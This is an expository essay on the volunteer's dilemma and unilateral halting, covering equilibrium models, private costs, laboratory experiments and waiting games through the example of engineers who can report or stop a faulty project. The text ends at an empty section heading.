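# Who Raises the Alarm? Incentives to Report Danger or Stop a Project under Private Information

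## The situation and the basic model

A volunteer's dilemma is a situation in which one person can benefit a whole group by making a sacrifice, but each member would rather someone else made it. Social scientists have applied the idea to bystanders at an emergency, firms that could punish a cartel member for undercutting the agreed price, and professors who could veto a spending plan that their students like. It also fits a common safety problem, in which several members of a team have reason to worry about a project and any of them could act, but whoever does will have to make a personal sacrifice.

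Five engineers work on the same project, and all have noticed signs of the same fault. If the project goes ahead with the fault, all five will suffer. Any of them could report it to the head of the project, and any of them has the authority to stop the work. Whoever takes either step faces a quarrel with the manager, weeks of extra work and perhaps a lost promotion. "Acting" will mean taking either step, except where the difference between them matters. In this example, the number of members is n = 5, the benefit to each if someone acts and the fault is avoided is v = 100, and a member's own cost of acting is c = 20.

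An engineer who is sure that a colleague will act does best to keep quiet, because she ends up with 100 if she stays silent and 80 if she acts. This is free riding, which means benefiting from what others do without contributing. If all five engineers do it, each ends up with nothing. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) gives the everyday example of a broken traffic signal on a busy road. Every driver could phone the authorities, but each can assume that another has done so, and the signal may go unreported.

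However, an engineer who knew that her four colleagues would stay silent would act, because 80 is better than nothing. Each engineer's best choice therefore depends on what she expects the others to do.

### Identical costs that everyone knows

The standard model comes from *Volunteer's Dilemma*, by the sociologist Diekmann (1985). It assumes that all members have the same cost and the same benefit, that they all know this, and that they choose at the same time without consulting each other. One person's action is enough. If several act, each bears the full cost and the group gains nothing extra.

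An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only her own. Look first for one in which all members behave alike, each staying silent with the same probability q. A member who acts gets v − c for certain. A member who stays silent gets v unless all n − 1 others are silent too, which happens with probability q^(n−1), so silence is worth v × (1 − q^(n−1)) on average. If acting were worth more than this, everyone would act, and then silence would pay better. If silence were worth more, nobody would act, and then acting would pay better. The two must therefore be equal, which gives

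q^(n−1) = c/v.

Each member is indifferent between acting and staying silent when the chance that nobody else acts equals c/v. A member is pivotal if their choice changes the outcome, given what the others do. An engineer is pivotal only when the other four are silent, so acting is worthwhile only if the chance of that is at least c/v.

Group failure is the event that action was worth taking and nobody took it. For that to happen the remaining member must be silent as well, so its probability is q^n, or (c/v)^(n/(n−1)). With c/v = 0.2 the formulas give these values:

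| Members | Chance that a given member acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% |

As the group grows, the chance of failure rises toward 20%. In a group of any size, a member is indifferent between acting and staying silent only if the chance that all the others are silent is 20%. Each member is therefore silent more often in a larger group, 20% of the time in a pair and 84% of the time in a group of ten. The larger group fails more often because this increase in silence outweighs the added number of people who could act.

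On average each engineer ends up with 80, the same as she would get by acting for certain. Nöldeke and Peña (2020) point out in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* that this payoff is the same for every group size. She gains nothing from having colleagues who might act, because the chance of a free ride and the risk of failure cancel out. This result depends on all engineers having the same costs. Battaglini and Palfrey show in *Welfare in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that when costs differ and are private, welfare per head rises with group size.

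The benchmark is the first best, the outcome that a planner who knew everything the members know would choose. The planner would have exactly one engineer act, for a total payoff of 5 × 100 − 20 = 480, compared with 400 in equilibrium. Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, identify two sources of waste in this game: sometimes nobody acts, and sometimes several people act when one would have been enough. With five engineers, about 67 of the shortfall of 80 comes from benefits lost when nobody acts, and about 13 comes from expected costs above the planner's 20.

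The five engineers would avoid part of the loss if each acted with the probability that would be best if everyone used it, an idea Diekmann discusses as superrationality. Each would then act 55% of the time, group failure would fall from 13% to under 2%, and each would get 87 on average. But an engineer who expected her colleagues to follow this rule could stay silent and get 96 on average. The rule is therefore not an equilibrium, and something outside the game would have to keep the engineers following it.

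### Why one engineer does not simply step forward

The game also has equilibria in which the members behave differently from one another. Suppose everyone expects the most senior engineer to act. She gets 80 by acting and nothing by staying silent, so she acts. Each of the others gets 100 by staying silent and 80 by acting, so they stay silent. Nobody gains by changing, and the outcome is the first best. There are five equilibria like this, one for each engineer.

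Reaching one of these equilibria is difficult. Each engineer prefers the four in which somebody else acts, and when all five are alike, the game gives no basis for choosing who it should be. If two engineers each believe that the other has the job, and the remaining three believe that one of those two has it, nobody acts. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, writes that members usually cannot reach these equilibria without coordination, and in his earlier article he concluded that only free communication gives the game a definite solution. This is also why so much of the theory concentrates on the equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike. Nöldeke and Peña defend that choice for groups whose members cannot tell their roles apart, but concede that it is less suitable for groups that meet repeatedly. Five engineers who have worked together for years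 may well know from habit who will complain. Their employer could also settle the matter by making one person responsible.

A visible difference between members can settle who acts without any agreement. If one bystander can swim and the others cannot, everybody expects the swimmer to jump in. Diekmann tested this with 328 students in Mannheim, whom he randomly assigned to ten versions of the game with about ten marks at stake. He analysed the 301 who showed that they understood the payoffs. In one two-person version, acting cost one player 10 and the other 50, and brought each a benefit of 100. The low-cost players failed to act 5% of the time, compared with 81% for the high-cost players, which is close to the equilibrium in which only the low-cost player acts.

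The equilibrium in which both players randomise gives very different figures for that pair, with the low-cost player silent 50% of the time and the high-cost player only 10%. This odd result arises because each player's probability of silence has to keep the other indifferent between acting and staying silent. A player with a cost of 10 will hesitate only if her partner is nearly certain to act. Few people reason like that, and Diekmann's students did not behave as if they did.

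In groups of five, the visible difference in costs helped much less. When one member had a cost of 40 and the other four had a cost of 50, the low-cost member stayed silent 70% of the time and the others 44% of the time, so the person best placed to act was the least likely to. The gap in costs was small, but in pairs the same gap had the expected effect, and the low-cost player stayed silent 33% of the time and the other player 55%.

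Diekmann also ran the game with identical costs, at c/v = 0.5. The formula predicts that each person stays silent 50% of the time in pairs and 84% of the time in groups of five. He observed 39% and 72%. If the five choose independently, the chance that nobody acts is 19% at the observed rate, compared with 42% at the predicted rate. People held back more in the larger group, as the theory predicts, but in both group sizes they acted considerably more often than it predicts. The effect of group size is less certain than this experiment suggests. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had groups of 3 to about 100 people play once, and found that individuals' readiness to act did not consistently rise or fall with group size.

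One likely reason for the extra action is that some people want to be the one who acts. Bergstrom and colleagues told the members of small groups that all but one of them had received a $10 bonus, and that the first to volunteer would give up $1 or $4 to help the unlucky one. Depending on the cost and on whether the room would learn the donor's name, between 15% and 36% of subjects volunteered at the first possible instant. Someone who was equally happy to let another person pay would have little reason to volunteer so quickly. Even at 15%, a randomly drawn group of five is more likely than not to include an eager volunteer. The share among the engineers could be much lower, however, because people like being seen to help an unlucky stranger but often don't like being seen to report a fault in a colleague's work.

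### What one member knows and the others do not

So far, each engineer has known everything about the others except what they will do. Real colleagues know less about each other. One may have savings and another a mortgage, and each alone knows how much a quarrel with the manager would hurt them. Private information is what one member of a group knows and the others know only as a probability distribution.

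An engineer's best choice depends on what she believes about her colleague's cost, what she thinks he believes about hers, what she thinks he thinks she believes about his, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by treating the situation as if a lottery before the game gave each player her private characteristics. Each player sees only her own draw, but everyone knows the odds. A strategy is then a plan for what a player would do after each draw she might receive. A Bayesian equilibrium is a set of such plans, one for each player, in which each player's plan is best for her given her private information and correct expectations of how the others behave.

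Two engineers are enough for an example. The benefit is still 100 to each, but acting costs either 20 or 90, with equal chances and independently for each engineer. Consider the plan "act if my cost is 20, stay silent if it is 90". If her colleague follows it, he acts half the time, and silence is worth 50 to her. Acting is worth 80 to her if her cost is low and 10 if it is high. So the same plan is best for her too, and the pair of plans is a Bayesian equilibrium. (When costs can take any value in a range, the plan becomes a cutoff, a cost below which a member acts and above which she does not.)

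In a quarter of cases both engineers have the high cost and neither acts. A planner who knew both costs would have told one of them to act, since the pair would gain 200 at a cost of 90. In another quarter both have the low cost and both act, although one would be enough. Each engineer behaves sensibly given what she knows, but the pair's total payoff averages 130, compared with a first best of 162.5.

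Private information also makes the randomising in Diekmann's game easier to believe. Hardly anyone tosses a coin to decide whether to report a fault, but MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Games with Incomplete Information* explains that small private differences in payoffs can produce the same pattern. Each person makes a definite choice based on her own payoffs, and colleagues who cannot see those payoffs are as uncertain about what she will do as if she had tossed a coin.

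The engineers can have private information about what they would lose by acting, how likely the fault is, and how much danger they will accept. Their estimates of the fault's likelihood differ because each may have seen a different test result, and none knows what the others have seen. Let K be an engineer's loss from stopping the project and H the harm to her if a dangerous project continues. If the probability of danger is p, she loses p × H on average by continuing and K by stopping, so she wants to stop when p is above K/H, which is her stop threshold.

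When members have different stop thresholds, one of them can stop a project that the others would rather continue. This differs from the case where only costs are private, in which everybody is glad if somebody acts and the danger is that nobody will. Suppose all five engineers agree that the probability of danger is 10%, and each would suffer a harm of 100. Stopping would cost four of them 30 each and the fifth, who has little stake in the project, only 5, so their thresholds are 30% and 5%. The fifth engineer wants to stop, and if any member can halt the work alone, the work halts. Stopping costs the five a total of 125 and averts an expected harm of 50, so a planner would have let the project continue.

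A larger team is more likely to include someone like this. If each member independently has a 10% chance of having a threshold low enough to stop the project, the chance that at least one does is 41% in a team of five and 65% in a team of ten. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related effect, in which the most willing member also decides for everyone. When several well-meaning people can each launch an initiative on their own judgement, it goes ahead more often than is optimal. The people in that paper share the same goals and differ in judgement, whereas the engineers here share an estimate and differ in what they stand to lose.

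### Raising a concern and halting

The severity of either problem depends on which step the engineers can take. Diekmann's assumption that one action is enough fits a halt well, because an engineer with the authority to stop the work does not have to persuade anyone, and a second halt adds nothing.

A concern helps only if the head of the project hears it, believes it and acts on it. If that happens with probability r, raising the concern is worth r × 100 to the engineer. Since raising it costs her 20, she will stay silent whenever r is below 20%, even if she knows that nobody else will speak. A team can therefore stay silent because its head listens poorly, even when nobody is free riding. A second report can also be useful, because two engineers may convince a project head who would have ignored one.

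The listener also catches mistakes. A false alarm is a concern or a stop when the project was safe. If an engineer with an unusually low stop threshold raises a concern, the head of the project can look into it and carry on, losing some time. If the engineer halts the work instead, all five bear the loss from stopping before anyone has checked whether she was right.

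## When the cost of acting is private

Suppose the five engineers all know the fault is real and that a single halt would avert it, but none knows how much a halt would cost the others.

In the usual model, members' costs are independent draws from the same distribution F, where F(c) is the probability that a member's cost is at most c. Everyone knows F, but each member sees only her own cost. Costs are easiest to measure as fractions of the benefit, so that v = 1 and the earlier cost of 20 against a benefit of 100 becomes 0.2.

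### The cutoff rule

An engineer with cost c gets v − c if she halts the work. If she stays silent, she gets v unless all her colleagues stay silent too, which happens with probability Q, so her expected payoff is v(1 − Q). Halting is better when v − c > v(1 − Q), or equivalently, when c < vQ.

She learns nothing about Q from her own cost, because the costs are independent. So whatever she expects her colleagues to do, her best plan is to use vQ as her cutoff.

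Now suppose everyone uses the same cutoff, c*. A colleague is silent if his cost is above c*, which has probability 1 − F(c*), and all n − 1 colleagues are silent with probability (1 − F(c*))^(n−1). This is Q. In equilibrium the cutoff that is best for her must be the one that the others are using, which gives

c* = v(1 − F(c*))^(n−1).

A member whose cost is exactly c* is indifferent, because her cost equals the benefit multiplied by the chance that she is pivotal. As c* rises, the cost at the cutoff rises and that product falls, so the two can be equal at only one cutoff shared by everybody.

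If costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then F(c) = c and the equation becomes c* = (1 − c*)^(n−1). For a pair this is c* = 1 − c*, so c* = 0.5. For three members the equation is quadratic and c* is about 0.38. For larger groups a computer can find the answer. Nobody acts if all n costs are above the cutoff, which has probability (1 − F(c*))^n. For comparison, the last column of the table shows Diekmann's game, in which every member has a cost of 0.5 and everyone knows this.

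| Members | Cutoff c* | Nobody acts, private costs from 0 to 1 | Nobody acts, known cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.38 | 24% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 20% | 42% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 14% | 46% |

The average cost is 0.5 in both games, and in both, each individual acts less often in a larger group. But when costs are private and spread widely, a larger group is less likely to fail, because it is more likely to include someone who loses almost nothing by halting the work.

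The table leaves out the case of a single engineer. If she knows that she is the only one who can act, she always will in this example, because her cost is never above 1. Adding a second engineer raises the chance of failure from zero to 25%. Adding more reduces it only slowly, and it is still about 3% with a hundred members. A single responsible engineer is less reliable if some people would not act even when alone, because the job might fall to one of them. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) studies this comparison between a group and one person, and the answer depends on how many people are willing to make the costly choice.

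The chance of failure approaches zero in very large groups only if some members have costs close to zero. Suppose every member would lose at least some amount, L, by acting. The cutoff cannot stay well above L as the group grows. If it did, a fixed share of members would act, so a large group would almost certainly include someone who acts, and nobody else would have a reason to. The cutoff therefore falls toward L. Multiplying the cutoff equation by another factor of 1 − F(c*) gives the chance of failure, (c*/v) × (1 − F(c*)). As c* approaches L, the second factor approaches 1 and the chance of failure approaches L/v. With v = 1, if the most secure engineer on a very large team would still lose 0.2 by halting the work, the team will fail about 20% of the time, however much the other costs vary.

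### What a pair loses

With two engineers and costs between 0 and 1, we can calculate exactly how far the equilibrium falls short. A planner who could see both costs would always have the engineer with the lower cost act. The lower cost averages 1/3, so the pair would get 2 − 1/3, or about 1.67, in total.

In equilibrium, at least one engineer acts 75% of the time, which is worth 1.5 to the pair. Each engineer acts half the time at an average cost of 0.25, so expected costs are 0.125 each and 0.25 for the pair. The net value is 1.25, which is 0.42 below the first best. Nothing is lost when exactly one engineer acts, because that engineer has the lower cost. About 0.33 of the loss comes from the quarter of cases in which both costs are above 0.5 and nobody acts. About 0.08 comes from the quarter in which both costs are below 0.5 and both engineers act.

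The pair might do much better if each engineer cared about her colleague's benefit as much as her own. Bergstrom (2017), in *Efficient Ethical Rules for Volunteer's Dilemmas*, looks for the rule that people would want everyone to follow if they chose it behind a "veil of ignorance", before learning whether their own cost was high or low. The rule must be the same for everyone, and each person still sees only her own cost.

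In the present model that rule is also a cutoff. Imagine raising everyone's cutoff slightly above c. This changes what a member does only if her cost is about c. She then pays c, and if all the others are silent, her action brings v to each of the n members. The cutoff should go up until the cost and the expected benefit are equal:

c = nv(1 − F(c))^(n−1).

This condition differs from the equilibrium condition only by the factor n, which appears because the member now counts everyone's benefit. For the pair, the equation is c = 2(1 − c), so each engineer should act if her cost is below 2/3.

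| Pair with costs from 0 to 1 | Nobody acts | Both act | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, cutoff 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 1.25 |
| Ethical rule, cutoff 0.67 | 11% | 44% | 1.33 |
| First best | 0% | 0% | 1.67 |

The ethical rule recovers only 0.08 of the missing 0.42. It more than halves the chance that nobody acts, but it also makes the two engineers duplicate each other's work much more often. The pair's problem is therefore due less to free riding than to neither engineer being able to see whether the other is better placed to act. In a group of five, where free riding is more severe, the ethical rule reduces the chance of failure from 20% to 5%.

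Even without seeing each other's costs, the two engineers could together do better than 1.33 if they could follow different rules. If they agreed in advance that one of them would always act, the pair would get 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 on average. The chosen engineer would keep to the agreement, like the senior engineer whom everyone expected to act. An organisation could also ask members about their costs before deciding who should act. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) study such schemes in *Organizing for Collective Action*, for tasks that need several participants.

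### More failures and higher welfare

Larger groups fail less often when costs range from 0 to 1, but that depends on how costs are distributed. Battaglini and Palfrey show that the chance of success can fall steadily as the group grows, while members' average payoff still rises. They also show that a member with a high enough cost is strictly better off in a larger group, and no member is worse off.

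This follows from the members' payoffs. A member with a cost c below c* acts and gets v − c. A member with a cost above c* stays silent and gets an expected payoff of v(1 − (1 − F(c*))^(n−1)). The cutoff equation sets v(1 − F(c*))^(n−1) equal to c*, so the silent member's expected payoff is v − c*. Every member's expected payoff is therefore v minus her own cost or the cutoff, whichever is smaller.

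Adding members lowers the cutoff, because at any given cutoff the others are less likely to all stay silent. Members who were already staying silent are better off in the larger group, while a member who acts in both groups gets v − c in each. As the group becomes very large, the cutoff approaches the lowest possible cost, and everyone's payoff approaches v minus that cost. Battaglini and Palfrey note that a member with the lowest possible cost would get the same payoff if she were alone, with nobody to free ride on.

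An example with costs spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.4 shows both effects together:

| Members | Cutoff | Nobody acts | Expected benefit per member | Expected cost per member | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 11.1% | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 18.3% | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 19.5% | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 20.0% | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The pair rarely fails, but its members incur high costs because each acts two-thirds of the time, and often both act. In a group of ten, each member acts only 15% of the time. The expected benefit per member is 0.08 lower than in the pair, but the expected cost is 0.15 lower, so each member is better off.

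Whether this is good news for a safety team depends on who suffers when nobody acts, because the calculation includes only the members' payoffs. If a fault would also injure customers, they gain nothing from the engineers' savings and face almost twice the risk of failure with ten engineers as with two. A regulator acting on the customers' behalf may care far more about the chance of failure than about the team's welfare.

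The result also requires the members' costs to be independent. If all the engineers have the same vindictive manager, an engineer who knows that a halt would cost her 0.3 can guess that it would cost her colleagues about the same. In the extreme case where all costs are equal, the game is Diekmann's again, and a larger group leaves each member no better off. Members of a larger group gain because someone else may have a much lower cost of acting, which is less likely when their costs have a common source. The model also assumes that the benefit to each member does not shrink as the group grows. This is reasonable if everyone is avoiding the same accident, but not if they are sharing a fixed bonus.

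### Uncertainty can make people more willing to act

*Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) finds that a player may become more likely to volunteer as uncertainty about other players' costs and benefits grows. *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma* (Healy and Pate, 2009) reports that Weesie's theory predicts this effect only in groups of more than two, and that uncertainty may make success less likely in small groups.

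In a group of five where everyone has a known cost of 0.2, each member acts 33% of the time. Suppose instead that members have private costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, which leaves the average unchanged. The third of members with the lowest costs now have costs below about 0.13. Acting is clearly worthwhile for them and for some members with slightly higher costs, so the chance that a given member acts rises to 38%.

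In a pair, each member with a known cost of 0.2 acts 80% of the time. When costs vary, maintaining that rate would require members with costs as high as 0.32 to act, but they would rather risk that neither member acts. Each member's probability of acting therefore falls to 71%, and the chance that neither acts doubles from 4% to 8%.

More generally, if costs are spread symmetrically around their average, uncertainty makes members more willing to act if they would otherwise act less than half the time, and less willing if they would otherwise act more often than that. Members act less often in larger groups, so uncertainty tends to help large groups and hurt small ones. With an average cost of 0.5, members of a pair act exactly half the time, so both columns of the first table begin at 25% and then move in opposite directions.

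### Group size in the laboratory

Diekmann's model predicts that larger groups will fail more often, but experiments have mostly not found this. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12. All players had the same cost and knew this. Each received 1 if anybody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did. Volunteering cost 0.2, a quarter of the 0.8 benefit.

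Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But the share of groups with no volunteer fell as groups grew, whereas the theory predicts a rise from 6% in pairs to 22% in groups of twelve. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), which uses the volunteer's dilemma in a theory of how voters inform themselves, reports the same pattern in the wider experimental record, where researchers find the fall in individual volunteering but typically not the rise in group failure.

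Goeree and colleagues explain their result with noisy choice. In a "quantal response equilibrium", people do not always choose the better option, but they choose it more often when its advantage is larger, and they expect others to behave in the same way. If g is the expected gain from acting rather than staying silent, the probability of acting is

1 / (1 + e^(−λg)),

where λ measures how strongly people respond to the gain. When λ is zero they might as well toss a coin, and when λ is very large they almost always choose the better option. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, had already applied this idea to the volunteer's dilemma, along with decisions such as whether to vote or run for office.

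Estimates of λ show how much difference the noise makes. *Application*, an online chapter, re-estimates the model with the data from the 2017 experiment and puts λ at about 11, almost exactly the original estimate. The table compares the model's fitted rates of volunteering with those in the exact equilibrium. The chances of failure follow from these rates if players choose independently.

| Group size | Acts, exact equilibrium | Acts, noisy choice | Nobody acts, exact equilibrium | Nobody acts, noisy choice |
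|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Noise pushes each player's chance of volunteering toward 50%. This makes players in a pair volunteer less, because they volunteer 75% of the time in the exact equilibrium, but it makes players in a group of twelve volunteer more. In the group of twelve, volunteering lowers a player's average payoff by about 0.13, yet one in five players volunteers anyway. At this level of noise, even a player who was certain that somebody else would volunteer would still volunteer about 10% of the time. When everyone has at least a 10% chance of volunteering, a large group is very unlikely to have no volunteers.

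Relying on this in a real team would be risky, because in this formula multiplying all the payoffs by a hundred makes the noise much less important unless λ changes too. An engineer who might volunteer absent-mindedly at a cost of a few cents is unlikely to halt a project that way when it could end her career.

### Private motives as private costs

The noise in this model can represent mistakes, but the same formula also describes people who make no mistakes and whose feelings about acting vary from one decision to the next in ways that nobody else can see. On the second reading, the noisy-choice model is a model of private costs, in which each player acts when her cost, adjusted for how she feels at that moment, is low enough.

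Some of these feelings seem to be lasting traits. Goeree and colleagues found that individuals differed more than a model with the same random noise for everyone could explain. They estimated a version in which some people get a private satisfaction, or "warm glow", from volunteering. If that satisfaction is worth d to a player, her effective cost is c − d, so players with the same money cost can have different private costs. If the warm glow outweighs the money cost for even a small share of people, the lowest effective cost is below zero, and the chance that nobody volunteers falls to zero as the group grows. They also tried a version in which people dislike it when more than one person volunteers.

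Some people at the other end of the distribution, unlike the engineers in the cutoff examples, would not act even if they had sole responsibility. In the bonus experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues, when only one subject could help the unlucky member, about 20% refused if helping cost $1 and about 40% refused if it cost $4.

When some people are unwilling to help, a larger group can be more likely to help than one person, because it is less likely to consist entirely of unwilling people. *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) gives this explanation for the results of an experiment with 80 people in Copenhagen. In each round, a "victim" began with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander paid 4 points to stop the loss. The victim had one, two or four bystanders. Each bystander chose in advance how many seconds to wait before helping, or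 never to help. The bystanders earned nothing by helping, so only concern for the victim or for their own conscience could motivate them.

When there was one bystander, 61% helped immediately and 25% never helped. With four bystanders, 11% chose to help immediately and 35% never to help. But the victim received help 75% of the time with one bystander, 93% with two and 98% with four. The increase from one to two bystanders was statistically significant, but the increase from two to four was not. A second part of the experiment, in which people responded in real time, showed a similar pattern.

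Campos-Mercade classifies about 30% of the bystanders as selfish because they never helped, whatever the group size. At that rate, a lone bystander would be selfish 30% of the time, but four randomly chosen bystanders would all be selfish less than 1% of the time. No bystander in the experiment always helped immediately, so eager volunteers are not a good explanation here. Most bystanders were willing to help but hoped someone else would do it first.

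*Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* reports a similar result from modified dictator games, in which people decide how much of their money to give away. Individuals gave less often when others could also give, but recipients were better off.

The comparison with a safety team is only partly encouraging. Helping in Copenhagen cost only about one Danish krone, and the victim's loss was obvious to everyone. If an engineer could lose her job for acting, the unwilling share could be much larger than 30%. If 80% of people would refuse to act even when nobody else could, a random group of five has about a one-in-three chance of containing nobody willing to act.

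### When players could not see each other's costs

In the experiments described so far, differences in private costs came from people's own feelings. Healy and Pate (2018) created such differences on purpose in *Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment*. At Loyola Marymount University, 144 students played 24 rounds in groups of two or six, with new partners in each round. Everyone in a group received $1 if anybody volunteered and nothing otherwise. Volunteering cost a player either $0.20 or $0.60, with equal probability. In some sessions players knew which costs were present in their group, and in others they knew only their own.

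Players used the information well when they had it. In pairs with unequal costs, the low-cost player volunteered 92% of the time and the high-cost player 16% of the time. In groups of six with three players of each kind, the rates were 53% and 7%. But Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues found in *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* that players do not necessarily settle on the equilibrium in which the low-cost player volunteers, even when it is the less risky one for players who are unsure what others will do.

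When costs were private, Healy and Pate compared behaviour with the equilibrium in which only low-cost players volunteer:

| Private costs | Pairs, predicted | Pairs, observed | Sixes, predicted | Sixes, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost player acts | 100% | 78% | 55% | 60% |
| High-cost player acts | 0% | 36% | 0% | 11% |
| Nobody acts | 25% | 21% | 30% | 18% |

The close match for low-cost players in groups of six is misleading, because Healy and Pate calculated the predicted 55% as if the other five players' costs were independent. In their design, either all six players had the same cost or three had a low cost and three a high one, so a low-cost player knew that at least two others also had a low cost. Correcting for this lowers the predicted rate of volunteering to about 42% and raises the predicted chance that a group fails to about 36%. The players therefore volunteered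 considerably more than the equilibrium predicts, and their groups failed half as often as predicted.

High-cost players account for much of the difference. If everyone in a group has a high cost, the group should always fail, because each player stays silent, hoping that somebody else has a low cost. At the rates Healy and Pate observed, such a group would fail only about half the time. Some high-cost players seem to have volunteered because they worried that nobody else would, or because they did not want to be the kind of person who leaves it to others.

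Hiding the costs raised the overall rate of volunteering from 37.5% to 46.5%. Weesie's effect may explain part of this rise but cannot explain all of it. The rate also rose in pairs, from 48% to 57%, although the equilibria that Healy and Pate used predict a small fall there, from 55% to 50%.

Players who knew the costs volunteered less but earned about $2.40 more over a session in which average earnings were about $20. Hiding the costs increased volunteering most in groups where everyone had a low cost, from 39% to 72%. If players chose independently, this cut the chance that nobody volunteered from about 24% to 4% in pairs, and from about 17% to under 1% in groups of six. But in groups of six where everyone had a high cost, volunteering fell from 21% to 10%, enough to raise the chance of failure from about 25% to 52%. In pairs with unequal costs, the low-cost player volunteered less often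 when she could not tell that her cost was the lower one, and the high-cost player volunteered more often. Again assuming independent choices, these changes raised the chance that neither volunteered from about 7% to 15%, and the chance that both did from about 14% to 29%.

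## When members can wait for someone else

An engineer can usually wait a week, see whether a colleague has halted the work, and then decide again. This removes the duplicated effort of the earlier models, because once one engineer has acted, the others can see that they don't need to. However, it also gives each of them a reason to delay.

Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, model waiting for someone else as a war of attrition, a contest in which holding out is costly and the first to give in, here by acting, loses. Every member gets the same benefit once somebody acts, and each member alone knows her own cost of acting. In equilibrium, members with higher costs wait longer, so the member with the lowest cost acts first, as a planner would want. If at least one member's cost is below the benefit, somebody eventually acts, and the group's loss comes from the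 delay.

*Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies groups whose members can act at regular intervals. For example, suppose two engineers can halt a project only at a monthly meeting. Each gains 1 if the project is halted, their costs of acting are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a payoff that arrives a month later is worth 10% less. If there were only one meeting, each would act if her cost was below 0.5. With more meetings to come, the cutoff is 0.24 at the first, 0.36 at the second and 0.43 at the third. An engineer with a cost of 0.3 stays silent at the first meeting because there is a 24% chance that her colleague will act, and she loses only a month if he does not. If he stays silent too, she learns that his cost is above 0.24, and she acts at the next meeting.

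### How long each member waits

Suppose the engineers can now act at any moment. Let T(c) be the time at which a member with cost c acts if nobody has acted earlier, and let ρ be the discount rate, here 10% a month.

Suppose that time has come, and she considers waiting a moment longer, dt. Acting now would give her v − c, so she loses ρ(v − c)dt by waiting. She gains only if someone else acts during that moment, in which case she saves c.

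The silence so far has told her that every colleague's cost is above c. The colleagues who would act during the next moment are those with costs between c and c + dc, where dc = dt/T′(c). If f is the density of F, a given colleague falls in that range with probability f(c)dc/(1 − F(c)), and she has n − 1 colleagues. At the moment when she acts, the expected gain from waiting must equal the loss:

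(n − 1) × [f(c)/(1 − F(c))] × c/T′(c) = ρ(v − c).

If the gain were larger she would wait longer, and if it were smaller she would already have acted. Rearranging gives

T′(c) = (n − 1) f(c) c / [(1 − F(c)) ρ (v − c)].

A member with no cost acts immediately, so T(0) = 0. For two engineers with costs between 0 and 1 and v = 1, the formula becomes T′(c) = c/[ρ(1 − c)²], and adding up the waiting time from zero gives

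T(c) = (1/ρ) × [c/(1 − c) + ln(1 − c)].

At a discount rate of 10% a month, an engineer with a cost of 0.2 waits about 0.3 months, one with a cost of 0.5 waits about 3 months, and one with a cost of 0.8 waits about 24 months. The wait rises steeply because an engineer with a high cost gains little by acting herself but a lot if her colleague acts instead. Half of all pairs wait less than three weeks, but the average wait is five months. In 4% of pairs, both costs are above 0.8 and neither engineer acts for about two years or more.

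When the two engineers can wait, their total payoff averages 1.40, compared with 1.25 when each has only one chance to act and 1.67 in the first best. This is better than the 1.33 under the ethical rule, but worse than the 1.5 when they agree that one particular engineer will always act. Under that agreement, the engineer who acts has the higher cost in half of cases, but there is no delay.

Engineers do no better when they are more patient, because halving the discount rate doubles every wait and leaves the discounted loss unchanged. Battaglini and Palfrey likewise find that a group of a given size cannot reach full efficiency even as the loss from delay approaches zero.

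### Larger groups

The formula multiplies each member's wait by n − 1, so an individual in a larger group waits much longer. But a larger group is also more likely to include someone with a very low cost. With costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second effect is stronger, and the average time until someone acts is 1/(nρ).

| Members | Wait of a member with cost 0.5 | Average time until someone acts | Average payoff, one chance to act | Average payoff, members can wait | First best per member |
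|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 5 months | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 12 months | 2 months | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 28 months | 1 month | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Battaglini and Palfrey prove that this direction holds in general when one person's action is enough. In a larger group, each member is more reluctant to act at every date, but success comes sooner and no member is worse off. As the group becomes very large, the delay disappears.

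The improvement depends on members having different costs. In *The Good Samaritan and Traffic on the Road to Jericho*, Bergstrom (2017) considers passers-by who come one after another upon someone in trouble. If they all have the same preferences, heavier traffic beyond a certain point does not shorten the expected wait for help, because each passer-by becomes less likely to stop. If their costs of stopping differ, heavier traffic brings help sooner.

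### Growing danger and deadlines

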